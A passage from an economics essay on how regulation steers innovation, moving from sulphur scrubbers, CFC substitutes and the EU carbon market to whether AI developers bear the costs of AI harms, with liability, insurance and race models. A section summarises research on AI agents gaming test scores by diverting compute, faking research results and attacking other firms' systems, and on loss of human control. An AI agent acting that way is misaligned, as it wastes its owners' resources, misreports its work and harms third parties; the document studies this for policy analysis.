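Farmers bought heat-resistant seed because it protected their own crops, but mitigation often has no such buyer. A power company that removes the sulphur from its smoke mostly helps people downwind, who may not be its customers. An engineer with a better way of removing sulphur may therefore have nobody to sell it to. Since the 1970s, governments have created buyers by requiring equipment, charging for pollution and banning chemicals. Inventors usually responded, but they didn't always work on the harm that the government wanted to reduce.

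### Two market failures

*A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) explains why technology for reducing pollution is "doubly underprovided by markets". Pollution is an externality, so a factory has little reason to buy cleaner equipment. Anyone who invents such equipment also captures only part of the benefit, because knowledge spills over to competitors and customers usually pay less than the invention is worth to them. Patents only partly prevent this.

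Suppose an inventor could design a filter for power stations at a research cost of $30 million. The filter would prevent $100 million of damage to people's health and cost power companies $20 million to install and run, so society would gain $50 million overall. But the companies bear only a tenth of the damage, and the inventor can collect only a quarter of what they gain from the filter.

| Policy | Companies' gain from the filter | Inventor's income | Inventor's research cost | Outcome |
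|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$10m | 0 | $30m | No filter |
| Companies pay for all the damage | $80m | $20m | $30m | No filter |
| Government pays half the research cost | −$10m | 0 | $15m | No filter |
| Government pays the whole research cost | −$10m | 0 | 0 | A filter that no company installs |
| Companies pay for all the damage and government pays half the research cost | $80m | $20m | $15m | A filter that companies install |

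The two problems multiply. Even if the filter cost nothing to install or run, the inventor would collect a quarter of a tenth of the benefit, or 2.5 per cent. Charging the companies for the damage makes them want the filter but still doesn't let the inventor recover the research cost, while paying for the research alone produces a filter that no company wants.

A high enough pollution charge could make the research worth funding without any other policy. If the companies had to pay $140 million for the $100 million of damage, they would gain $120 million from the filter, and the inventor's quarter of that gain would just cover the research. But companies would then also spend up to $1.40 on other measures to prevent each dollar of damage. Jaffe and colleagues prefer a price on pollution as the main policy, supplemented by support for research. According to an article in Grist, an environmental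 magazine, Carolyn Fischer and Richard Newell, among others, found that this combination costs less than either policy alone.

Firms can also do too much research. A company may develop a slightly better product mainly to take sales from a rival, which does more for the company than for society. Jaffe and colleagues accept that this happens, but the evidence they cite suggests that this effect is smaller than the benefits others get from a firm's research without paying for it.

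Jaffe and colleagues are most doubtful about the market when it comes to catastrophes. They find it hard to see how it would supply the technology needed against catastrophic climate change, even if polluters paid the right price for the harm they were expected to cause. Nobody knows how bad the change will be or how strictly governments will respond, so nobody can tell what such technology would earn. Investors also know less about a research project than the people proposing it, so they demand a higher return for the risk.

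### How much of the benefit inventors collect

Popp estimated that the median energy patent in 13 energy-intensive industries eventually saved its users $14.5 million of energy, while the industries spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent. He also estimated that a single patent for scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from power station exhaust, saved power companies $6 million in total, compared with about $1.5 million spent on research.

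The savings were therefore about six times the research cost for energy patents and four times for scrubber patents. If firms do research until it is no longer profitable, they should earn roughly what they spend on it. Inventors would then have collected about 16 per cent of the savings from energy patents and 25 per cent from scrubber patents. These shares are rough, since a firm's best projects may earn far more than they cost.

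Popp's figures understate the total benefit because they count only the money that energy users and power companies saved, not the gain from cleaner air to people downwind. But Popp warns that research elsewhere may bring smaller returns. These industries use so much energy that savings were likely to be large, and private firms tend to pick the most promising projects. A government that greatly expanded energy research would have to fund some less promising ones.

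Clean inventions seem to help other inventors more than dirty ones do. *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies* (Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen, 2013) compared patent citations for nearly 1.2 million inventions in transport and electricity between 1950 and 2005. Later patents cited clean inventions 43 per cent more often than dirty ones overall, 49 per cent more often in electricity and 35 per cent more often in transport.

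Inventors in some fields may cite more than those in others. To allow for this, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives a citation more weight if it comes from a highly cited patent and less if that patent cites many others. Clean inventions still scored higher. In stock market data, a new invention also added more to a company's value when it drew on clean knowledge.

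Clean technology's spillover advantage probably comes from its being new. Its spillovers were roughly as large as those from information technology, and smaller than those from robots and nanotechnology. Inventions that make fossil fuels burn more efficiently fell between clean and dirty ones. The comparison with other new technologies weakens the case for favouring clean research over all other research, because a subsidy that drew engineers away from robotics would gain nothing in spillovers. It also suggests that markets under-invest most in young fields, such as AI safety, where each discovery is most useful to other people.

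### Sulphur scrubbers before and after 1990

In 1977, the US Congress required most new coal-fired power stations to fit scrubbers that removed 90 per cent of their sulphur dioxide. Congress wanted to protect the jobs of high-sulphur coal miners, because power companies might otherwise have met the pollution limits by buying low-sulphur coal. The rule gave scrubber makers a guaranteed market, but power companies gained nothing by removing more than the required 90 per cent.

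The Clean Air Act of 1990 replaced this rule with tradable permits. From 1995, the 263 dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and they could sell any permits they didn't use. For a plant whose coal gave off 100,000 tons a year, a scrubber that removed 95 per cent instead of 90 kept another 5,000 tons out of the air. This improvement was worth nothing to the plant under the old rule, but it was worth $500,000 a year with permits at $100 each, about the level to which prices soon fell.

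Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, examined 180 scrubbers to see whether the change affected what engineers worked on. Under the 90 per cent rule, 44 per cent of new scrubbers removed exactly 90 per cent and only 17 per cent removed more. Nearly all the rest, which removed less than 90 per cent, were at plants with emissions low enough to qualify for a 70 per cent requirement. Of the scrubbers that started up in the 1990s, when the old rule no longer applied, 73 per cent removed at least 95 per cent.

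Popp also estimated how much each patent contributed. Patents from before 1990 lowered the cost of running a scrubber but hardly improved removal. Four years after it was granted, an average patent from that period had raised the removal rate by 0.0003 per cent. A patent from the 1990s raised it by 0.024 per cent, 80 times as much, and also lowered running costs. A typical year's patents in the 1990s together raised removal by about 1.6 per cent.

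Popp tested whether the earlier patents contained good ideas for removing more sulphur that nobody used until the law gave them a reason to. He assumed that an idea took 17 years to have its greatest effect, so inventions from the late 1970s would have had the most effect just as permit trading began. Even under this assumption, the earlier patents did almost nothing to improve removal. The engineers had apparently worked on cutting costs because only cost mattered to their customers.

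Scrubber patents became less common, however. They had peaked long before 1990 and did not recover under the new law, so patent counts alone would favour the older law. Power companies could now cut emissions in any way they liked, and many bought low-sulphur coal, which had become cheaper to ship after the government deregulated the railways. In 1995, scrubbers accounted for 45 per cent of the reduction in sulphur emissions, and other methods, mainly switching fuels, accounted for the rest.

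The improvement in scrubbers in the early 1990s didn't last either. *Adopt or Innovate* (Calel 2020) extended Popp's data and found that the removal rate of newly installed scrubbers fell again after a surge of installations in the mid-1990s. It also reports that most of the progress in scrubbers' performance and capital cost came well before permit trading. The permit market seems to have improved the direction of research for only a few years.

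Other American permit markets produced even less invention. A market in nitrogen oxide permits led power companies to install catalytic equipment that already existed, while patents for controlling nitrogen oxides fell sharply. When refiners could trade the right to put lead in petrol, they adopted the main substitute technology, but the equipment barely got cheaper. Calel explains that stricter and more prescriptive rules had already brought these technologies to maturity. A patent study co-written by Hounshell supports this for nitrogen oxides. Inventors in Japan, Germany and the United States developed the controls only after governments imposed strict limits.

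Permit markets therefore don't always produce more invention than rules do. A power company that can meet its limit with existing equipment and cheaper coal doesn't need anything new. This is good for its customers, and is a problem only if existing methods can't eventually eliminate the harm.

### The ozone layer

In 1974, two chemists showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) might be destroying ozone in the upper atmosphere. Ozone shields people from ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and eye damage. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans. The United States banned CFC spray cans from 1978, but manufacturers could replace those with simple pumps.

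Finding substitutes for the other uses was much harder. Dugoua (2023) reports in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that some manufacturers began research in the late 1970s and stopped around 1981. The danger from CFCs hadn't changed, but manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much and saw little sign that regulators would make anyone buy them, so they no longer expected a market.

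Dugoua then counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 molecules experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. Both counts stayed low until 1987, thirteen years after the original warning and two years after scientists found a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. That year, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998. Work on the substitutes then grew year after year.

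To estimate how much of the growth was due to the agreement, Dugoua compared the substitutes with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. On this comparison, the agreement raised patents by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent. Dugoua also used a synthetic control, which weights the comparison chemicals so that together they resemble the substitutes as closely as possible before 1987. This reduced the estimates to 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles. The true effect is uncertain, but even on the lower estimate the agreement more than doubled patents.

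The ozone case also provides evidence on large price changes, whereas the energy studies cover only modest ones. According to a 1983 forecast, freezing CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent. Dugoua divides the 135 per cent increase in patents by these figures and gets an elasticity of 0.14 to 0.27. For such large changes, however, the result depends on the formula. If each doubling of the price has the same proportional effect, as in the response rule used for AI developers, a 6- to 11-fold rise in prices and a 2.35-fold rise in patents give an elasticity of 0.36 to 0.48, close to the energy estimates. Governments later moved to a complete ban, so the real pressure may have been greater than forecast, which would make the elasticity lower.

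Consumers probably didn't cause the increase, because patents grew about as much for molecules never used in consumer products as for the rest. Dugoua points out that patents rose gradually after the signing, and that the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had finished the research earlier and kept it secret until the agreement made it valuable, she argues, they would have filed a burst of patents straight after the signing.

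Calel doubts that the controls on CFCs led to much invention. He writes that a competitive replacement already existed in the late 1980s, and that the necessary advances came from earlier investments. Chemists had known of the substitute molecules for decades, and two were already in production, but one was too toxic for most uses other than foams and the other would have required redesigned refrigerators. Companies still had to learn how toxic the remaining molecules were, how to make them cheaply in bulk and how to adapt existing machinery. Calel's account is compatible with Dugoua's if "already existed" refers to molecules rather than working products, but then most of the research still lay ahead in 1987, as Dugoua argues.

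The agreement also protected companies that invested in substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban products made with CFCs. A manufacturer could therefore develop an expensive substitute without expecting a foreign rival to undercut it by using CFCs. Governments tightened the targets as the substitutes improved, and agreed by 1992 to phase out CFCs completely. Research had made stricter limits cheaper to agree to, and those limits gave companies a reason to do more research.

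This success was limited to ozone. The original rule rewarded companies for protecting the ozone layer, regardless of their substitutes' other effects. Some of those substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to phase them down as well.

### The European carbon market

The European Union introduced a permit market for carbon dioxide in 2005. It covered more than 12,000 power stations and industrial plants, which produced about 40 per cent of the Union's greenhouse gas emissions. Only plants above a certain size needed permits, so a company with one large plant could fall under the scheme while an equally big company with several small plants did not.

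Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used this accident of design to compare similar companies with and without permits. In its first five years, the scheme raised low-carbon patenting by 36.2 per cent among the 3,428 regulated firms they could match well. Across all 5,500 regulated firms in their data, the increase was 9.1 per cent. The firms didn't cut back on other inventions to achieve this.

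But regulated firms file only a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, so their additional inventions raised the total at the European Patent Office by less than 1 per cent. The carbon market accounted for only about 2 per cent of the surge in low-carbon patenting after 2005. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no clear response among 12,000 other companies likely to sell technology to regulated firms or buy it from them.

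That last result matters because outside suppliers often do much of the inventing. *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation?*, the think tank ITIF's summary of a review by Popp, reports that studies confined to regulated firms can underestimate a policy's effect on innovation by 71 per cent. If suppliers did respond to the carbon market, the effect was too small or too scattered for Calel and Dechezleprêtre to detect.

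Regulated firms responded more strongly than the energy studies would suggest. Permits averaged about €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide between 2005 and 2009. Calel and Dechezleprêtre calculate that this would raise industrial energy prices by around 5 per cent, which at Popp's elasticity would eventually add less than 2 per cent to energy patents. Companies may also have considered future permit prices. Contracts for future permits consistently cost more than permits for immediate use, which suggests that traders expected the limit to tighten.

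Calel later studied about 900 British firms, roughly half of them in the scheme, using data on research spending as well as patents. Regulated firms increased both low-carbon patents and low-carbon research spending by 20 to 30 per cent, which amounted to 100 to 150 extra patents and £350 million to £450 million of extra research over eight years. Calel calls the estimates "more suggestive than definitive", because few companies do such research and some versions of the calculation put the effect much closer to zero.

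The British firms didn't become noticeably cleaner per unit of output during the same period. They seem to have done the opposite of companies in the American sulphur market, which had adopted existing equipment and invented little. Calel suggests they differed because governments had only recently begun to regulate carbon, so there was no mature equipment to buy.

### Whether carbon prices bring deep change

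Economists disagree about how much such results matter. *The effect of carbon pricing on technological change for full energy decarbonization* (Lilliestam, Patt and Bersalli, 2021) reviewed studies of whether existing carbon prices had helped to eliminate emissions rather than just reduce them. It found that companies had made some changes in how they ran existing plants, such as burning gas instead of coal, but that the prices had no appreciable effect on technology. Every study it reviewed that looked at investment in zero-carbon technology found no effect.

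Critics replied that the reviewers had overlooked some of the literature and expected too much of policies that were often weak. The critics concluded from the wider evidence that carbon pricing had a small but statistically significant positive effect on low-carbon innovation. The reviewers then added more studies and also reported an increase in innovation, which they called weak. By then the two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than about whether a small effect mattered.

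For a country that wants to end its emissions, the reviewers have the stronger argument. Estimates cited by Calel and Dechezleprêtre suggest that the European carbon market initially cut emissions by 50 to 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 3 to 6 per cent of the emissions it covered. Power companies made most of these cuts by running gas plants before coal plants. Doing so could cut at most about 300 million tonnes a year, no more than a tenth of the reduction the European Union needed to meet its target of an 80 per cent cut by 2050. Gas plants still emit carbon dioxide, so the cheapest way to meet an early target may do little to prepare a country for later targets.

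However, a weak response to a low price doesn't show that a high price would fail. Dugoua and Gerarden used a carbon price of $51 a tonne, the American government's estimate of the damage. That was about four times the average European permit price in those first years. The permits also covered only two-fifths of European emissions, so the average charge across all European emissions was about €4 a tonne. In most of the world there was no charge, and even in 2013 carbon markets covered only a little over 20 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency raised the damage estimate to about $190 a tonne in 2023.

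Even a carbon price equal to the damage would probably not transform research by itself. At the exchange rates of the time, $51 a tonne would have raised European industrial energy prices by roughly 20 per cent, and $190 by roughly 70 per cent. With Popp's elasticity, energy patents would eventually rise by about 6 per cent at $51 and 21 per cent at $190. The response could be larger for technologies that replace fossil fuels altogether, as it was for clean cars. But inventors would still collect only part of the benefit of their inventions at any carbon price.

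Lilliestam and colleagues would still use carbon pricing to raise money for public investment and to push out coal once cleaner technologies are nearly ready to compete, according to RIFS, a research institute in Potsdam. This reverses the usual order, in which the price comes first and the inventions follow.

### What public research money adds

Governments can fund research before any customer wants the result. ITIF reports strong evidence that government research leads to innovation, although this often takes several years because the work starts further from a finished product. An American programme of grants to small companies doubled their chances of surviving and of giving investors a profitable exit. The case for such funding is strongest for the technologies furthest from the market, because a carbon price helps them least.

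Research subsidies can also fail. In some of the studies that ITIF summarises, stricter regulation increased innovation in energy efficiency while subsidies did not. One possible reason, suggested by the filter example, is that a subsidy makes research cheaper but doesn't create demand for the product, so a company that expects no sales may still not do the research.

The ozone case shows that demand can drive a lot of innovation without subsidies. Dugoua knows of no programme that specifically funded research on CFC substitutes, yet companies did this research on a large scale and filed more than 96 per cent of the patents. They could start from molecules that were already known, and their deadline was about ten years away. Private investors would find it much harder to wait for a technology that needs twenty years of basic science.

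Jaffe and colleagues compare public climate research to defence procurement. National defence is a public good, so governments decide which missiles they need and buy them rather than expecting the market to supply them. A stable climate is also a public good, so a government could reasonably choose particular technologies to fund, even though economists usually advise leaving such choices to companies.

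### What turned research towards the harm

The clearest lesson from the scrubbers is that engineers need a reward for each further reduction in harm. The 90 per cent rule created a market for their work but gave them no reason to exceed 90 per cent. Regulators can provide that reward by pricing every ton emitted or by repeatedly tightening limits, as they did for CFCs.

A company may prefer not to invent anything if it expects the regulator to tighten the limit to match its best invention. Popp mentions this possibility for scrubbers but does not test it. Holding back was riskier for the CFC makers, because several were working on similar chemicals and a rival could patent first.

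The limit also has to be stricter than existing technology can cheaply meet. Permit markets for sulphur, nitrogen oxides and lead let companies comply using methods they already had, and they did. The Montreal Protocol began with easy cuts, through recycling and less wasteful use, and later required a phase-out that refrigerator makers couldn't achieve without new chemicals. They had time to do the research and good reason to believe that the deadline would hold. The same industry had stopped its research in 1981, when regulation began to look unlikely, even though the danger was as great as before.

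All of these policies relied on measurable quantities. An inspector can test the gas in a chimney, and a customs officer can count drums of CFCs, but no instrument measures the hazard in Gan's equation. A regulator who can't measure a harm has to require equipment or a procedure instead, and companies then have the same reason as the buyers of scrubbers to comply as cheaply as they can.

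## How much of the danger AI developers bear

AI developers pay no charge for the hazard they create, unlike power companies with tradable permits, which pay for every ton of sulphur they emit. The second premise of the optimists' argument is that rising danger raises the profit from safety for those able to supply it. Without such a charge, this premise depends on developers bearing the harm in other ways, which can include lost sales, a damaged reputation, lawsuits, insurance premiums or fines. The share of expected harm that a developer would bear, called the pass-through, depends heavily on who gets hurt.

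An AI agent that maintains a company's software might delete the company's own database, break into someone else's servers to finish a task, or be one of many agents in a catastrophe that leaves people permanently unable to control AI.

| Harm | Who suffers | How the harm reaches the developer | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's task fails | The customer | The customer leaves or pays less | High, if the customer notices |
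| Damage to third parties | People who never dealt with the developer | Lawsuits, bad publicity, regulation | Partial, and never more than the developer owns |
| Catastrophe | Almost everyone, including the developer | The developer loses everything it has | A tiny share of the total |

### Failures that customers notice

Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or present invented claims as fact. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that this unreliability has slowed the use of AI in high-stakes fields such as banking, so a developer that solved it would win a lot of business. He expects competition to produce plenty of safety work on frequent faults that cost customers money, because such work is hard to separate from improving the product.

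Many customers reach an AI model through a product that another company has built on it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers the bad publicity or the fine, and the provider doesn't. Both can pay for extra safety training. An agency's cost for each sale is:

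cost = a + b / n^β

Here n is the amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β measures how fast that accident cost falls as n grows. If β is 1, doubling the data halves it.

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it takes business from the other agencies. Because part of its gain is their loss, the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. With five agencies, a β of 1 and services that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), his formulas imply that the agencies do about 1.5 times as much safety training as would maximise those profits. If travellers' gains count too, the same agencies do about 3 per cent less than would be best, and this measure leaves out any harm that accidents do to the travellers.

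The provider may invest too little because it has to bargain over its fee and collects only part of what the agencies gain. If it collects half, and if quadrupling its training data only doubles the data's value to the agencies, it invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry. In this case the agencies make up the difference. Their chatbots end up just as safe, but each agency pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

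Customers can make up the difference only for faults they know about. Tsoy limits the model to ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more training data and excludes catastrophes. In the model, a minimum safety standard never lowers investment in safety, but a very strict one could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

### Agents that waste their owners' computing power

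An AI agent can also cost its owner money without causing an accident. It might spend computing power on passing the tests for a piece of software without solving the problem that the software was meant to solve. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines whether prices limit this kind of waste. The agents in the model care about two things, their firm's profit and a score such as a test result. Each agent diverts computing power from useful work until:

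share of profit the firm expects to keep × profit from one more unit of useful work = score from one more unit of diverted work

Prices restrain the agents. If agents throughout the economy divert more power, employees have a smaller amount of useful AI work to build on, so firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to useful work. This works only if the agents put some weight on profit, because an agent that pursued only its score would ignore wages.

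The restraint weakens when diversion also endangers other firms, as it would if agents attacked other companies' systems. Pinter assumes that more diversion raises the probability of an economy-wide loss. If such a loss would destroy half of all output, and its probability rose from zero to 20 per cent, firms would expect to lose a tenth of their profits. Useful work would then be worth a tenth less to the agents, but their scores would be worth as much as before, so they would divert more and the probability would rise again. The same economy can settle at a low or high level of diversion, depending on how much risk the agents expect.

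Owners can pay to check what their agents do. But if every firm spends more on checking and keeps the same amount of AI, people aren't necessarily better off. The agents do more useful work, firms compete for employees, and higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement. Pinter finds that shifting a small amount of money from AI capacity to checking can make people better off, provided firms do it together. A single firm has too little reason to make this shift, because it treats the economy-wide risk as beyond its influence.

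Nobody has measured how much real agents value such scores. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible figures, and their central answers implied little diversion and hardly any effect from shared risk, but this is weak evidence. The model does include a case in which the pass-through is nearly complete. AI developers use their own agents for research, so an agent that fakes its results wastes the developer's computing power.

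### Damage to strangers

The owner of the hacked servers may not be the AI developer's customer, in which case they can't put pressure on it by cancelling a subscription. They can sue, but would have to show whose agent did the damage and why its developer was legally responsible. When many agents from different companies interact, proving this may be impossible. Trout thinks courts would be unlikely to hold developers liable for many harms of this kind unless the law changed.

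Even a victim who wins in court may not get paid. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the damage it could do. For example, a developer might have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $80 million a year might halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $100 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth its cost. A developer with $200 billion of assets would buy it, but one with $5 billion would not. The smaller developer can lose at most $5 billion, which means the precaution would save it only $25 million a year.

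Compulsory insurance would change the small developer's decision. An insurer that had to pay the full $20 billion would charge at least $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it, so the developer would save money by taking the precaution. But it wouldn't buy such a policy voluntarily, because even at the lower premium it would spend $180 million a year on the policy and the precaution to avoid an expected loss of its own of only $50 million.

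Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, looked at which developers could pay for $20 billion of damage. He chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, because their investors might have supplied more money or might have fled. Both companies have grown a great deal since.

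He had thought that limited assets were the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that they were not. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That seems right for a $20 billion accident, but the figure is based on what insurers can pay, not on how much damage AI could do. No developer could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, so all of them are judgment-proof against the harms that worry safety researchers most.

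In 2025, insurance brokers generally expected companies' existing policies to pay for most of the AI failures seen so far, such as hallucinations and copyright violations, though some insurers had begun to exclude AI. But Trout thought existing policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limited how much the insurer would pay for any one error. He concluded that the economy was largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

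More insurance wouldn't automatically mean more safety, because an insured company has less to lose from an accident and may take less care. Economists call this moral hazard. The insurer can counteract it by inspecting the company, charging careless customers more or paying for safety research. Trout thinks this would work best if the law required the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, preferably one they owned jointly. Such an insurer would have good reason to fund research that protected all its members. It couldn't insure anyone against human extinction, but he expects measures against smaller catastrophes would also help to prevent the largest ones, to the extent that they share causes.

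### Reputation and regulation

A serious accident would also hurt developers that had nothing to do with it. Trout compares such an accident to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station, because it would damage the whole industry's reputation. If there were five developers of the same size and the public distrusted them all equally, the one at fault would suffer only a fifth of the industry's loss. The other four would have good reason to push for common standards, but each would also be tempted to save money on its own precautions.

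Regulation so far adds little to the share of the danger that AI developers bear. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Most of this risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, sets no penalties. A plan can still influence a company's staff and customers, but the company may face no consequences if it breaks a voluntary promise.

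### Safety research that also protects rivals

A published safety method is a public good. Suppose a method would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, spread evenly across the models of five developers. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm from its own models would gain $20 million, or 2 per cent of the total benefit. If the research cost $50 million, no single developer would fund it, even though it would be worth 20 times its cost. Full liability would raise the developer's gain to $200 million and make the research worthwhile for it, but the developer would still ignore four-fifths of the benefit.

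The risk of a shared catastrophe makes developers more willing to publish safety methods. A developer that finds a way to make a catastrophe less likely becomes safer by sharing it, since a catastrophe caused by a rival would ruin that developer too. It therefore has less reason to hide such a method than to hide a capability advance. But the research costs more than publishing the results, and each developer would prefer that someone else paid for it.

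Trout argues that developers do too little safety research partly because of these spillovers and the high upfront cost. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the question mentioned everyday faults such as biased decisions, which he takes as a sign that research on catastrophes is especially neglected. The experts may be wrong, though, about what the research would achieve.

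### Two reasons to race

Premise 2 holds well for faults that customers notice, and competition between developers strengthens it there. It holds poorly for catastrophe, where competition makes matters worse because a developer that slows down to work on safety may lose its lead.

Gan models a race between three developers and separates two forces that speed it up. First, the developers compete for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the largest share of the market, but only at its rivals' expense. Second, a catastrophe would destroy the value of all three companies, but each developer counts only its own loss, a third of the total, when choosing its speed.

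To measure these forces, Gan calculates how much safer one more month of delay must be before a developer accepts it. He uses the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard added up over the whole takeoff period. The required reduction is:

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a developer dislikes waiting for its profits. κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Three developers acting jointly would accept a delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by r, or 0.0025. A developer acting alone needs three times that reduction, 0.0075, because it counts only a third of the hazard. Competition for the prize adds 0.075, so the developer refuses any delay that lowers the cumulative hazard by less than about 0.083, which is 33 times the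 joint requirement.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces at work | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Uncounted hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Neither force alone would come close to producing the full race. The contest adds more risk than the uncounted hazard, but its share depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but 39 per cent if the uncounted hazard has already been removed.

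These figures are not estimates of what real developers would do. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model is therefore not evidence that developers are racing. When Gan lowers the assumed risk from 75 to 25 per cent, a common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. At the lower risk, the contest accounts for less than half of the difference, averaged over the two orders of removal.

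The 69-month delay also looks extreme, because delay carries almost no penalty in the model. Developers discount the future at only 3 per cent a year, and the model leaves out both their revenue from customers and what customers lose by waiting. If the delay is capped at 12 months, the best common rule lowers the risk from 75 to 47 per cent.

The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The common rule in the model maximises the developers' joint value and ignores everyone else's losses from a catastrophe. So even three completely selfish companies would want to slow down, if each could be sure the others would too. Gan finds that one developer can achieve little alone. If it cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the risk falls to 57 per cent.

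### Safety gains that developers spend on speed

Gan also models a requirement that all three developers put 25 per cent of their compute into safety research instead of 5. The risk falls only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With more safety research, delay prevents less harm, so the developers put all their remaining compute, 75 per cent of the total, into capability research and leave none for customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

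Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it produced 25 per cent more protection and developers kept to their old speed, the risk would fall to 63 per cent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. Across the cases in which Gan makes safety research more productive, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. Because success in safety research makes the danger grow faster, the third premise, that the response is large and fast enough, becomes harder to satisfy.

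Cheaper computing power could also help or hurt. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that divide their compute between safety and performance. More compute for safety makes a disaster less likely, but better performance makes the system harder to keep safe. When compute becomes cheaper, identical developers buy more of it for both purposes, and the result depends on how quickly safety becomes harder. In their formula:

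safety = constant × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. With square-root returns to both kinds of compute, doubling both improves the odds by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5, leaves them unchanged if θ is 1, and worsens them by 16 per cent if θ is 1.5. Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI. Compute subsidies also have mixed effects. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a single developer's compute can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely if the subsidy is big enough to put rivals out of contention. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous.

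### More competitors

More developers usually mean a faster race. In the main version of Gan's model, the risk is 53 per cent with two developers, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

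Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they race even though winning has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that leaves the race would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This is a serious problem for Shah's argument that nobody wants to build unaligned AI. A developer may fear a catastrophe as much as anyone and still see little to gain from stopping alone, because that would do little to reduce its own danger.

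The same reasoning may explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on the race. A common rule lets a company slow down without falling behind its competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms is below a certain threshold, giving each firm more resources makes the resulting AI safer and brings it sooner. Above that threshold, extra resources make the AI more dangerous.

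Publishing capability research openly might also slow the race. In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, developers keep some findings private and publish others late, and foreign developers can read whatever they publish.

### When danger slows the race

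The developers in Gan's model choose a speed at the start and never change it, but real companies can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two firms that can do this may restrain themselves without a regulator. In the paper's model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle.

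What the firms do depends on the hazard. Write α for the rate at which a firm's profit grows when it develops at top speed, β for the rate at which its profit shrinks when its rival does so, and g for the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. If the hazard is constant beyond the safe point, there are three possibilities:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because each does better by racing
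- between that value and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to the safe pace
- above (1 − g)α, racing forever no longer makes sense, even against a rival that would never slow down

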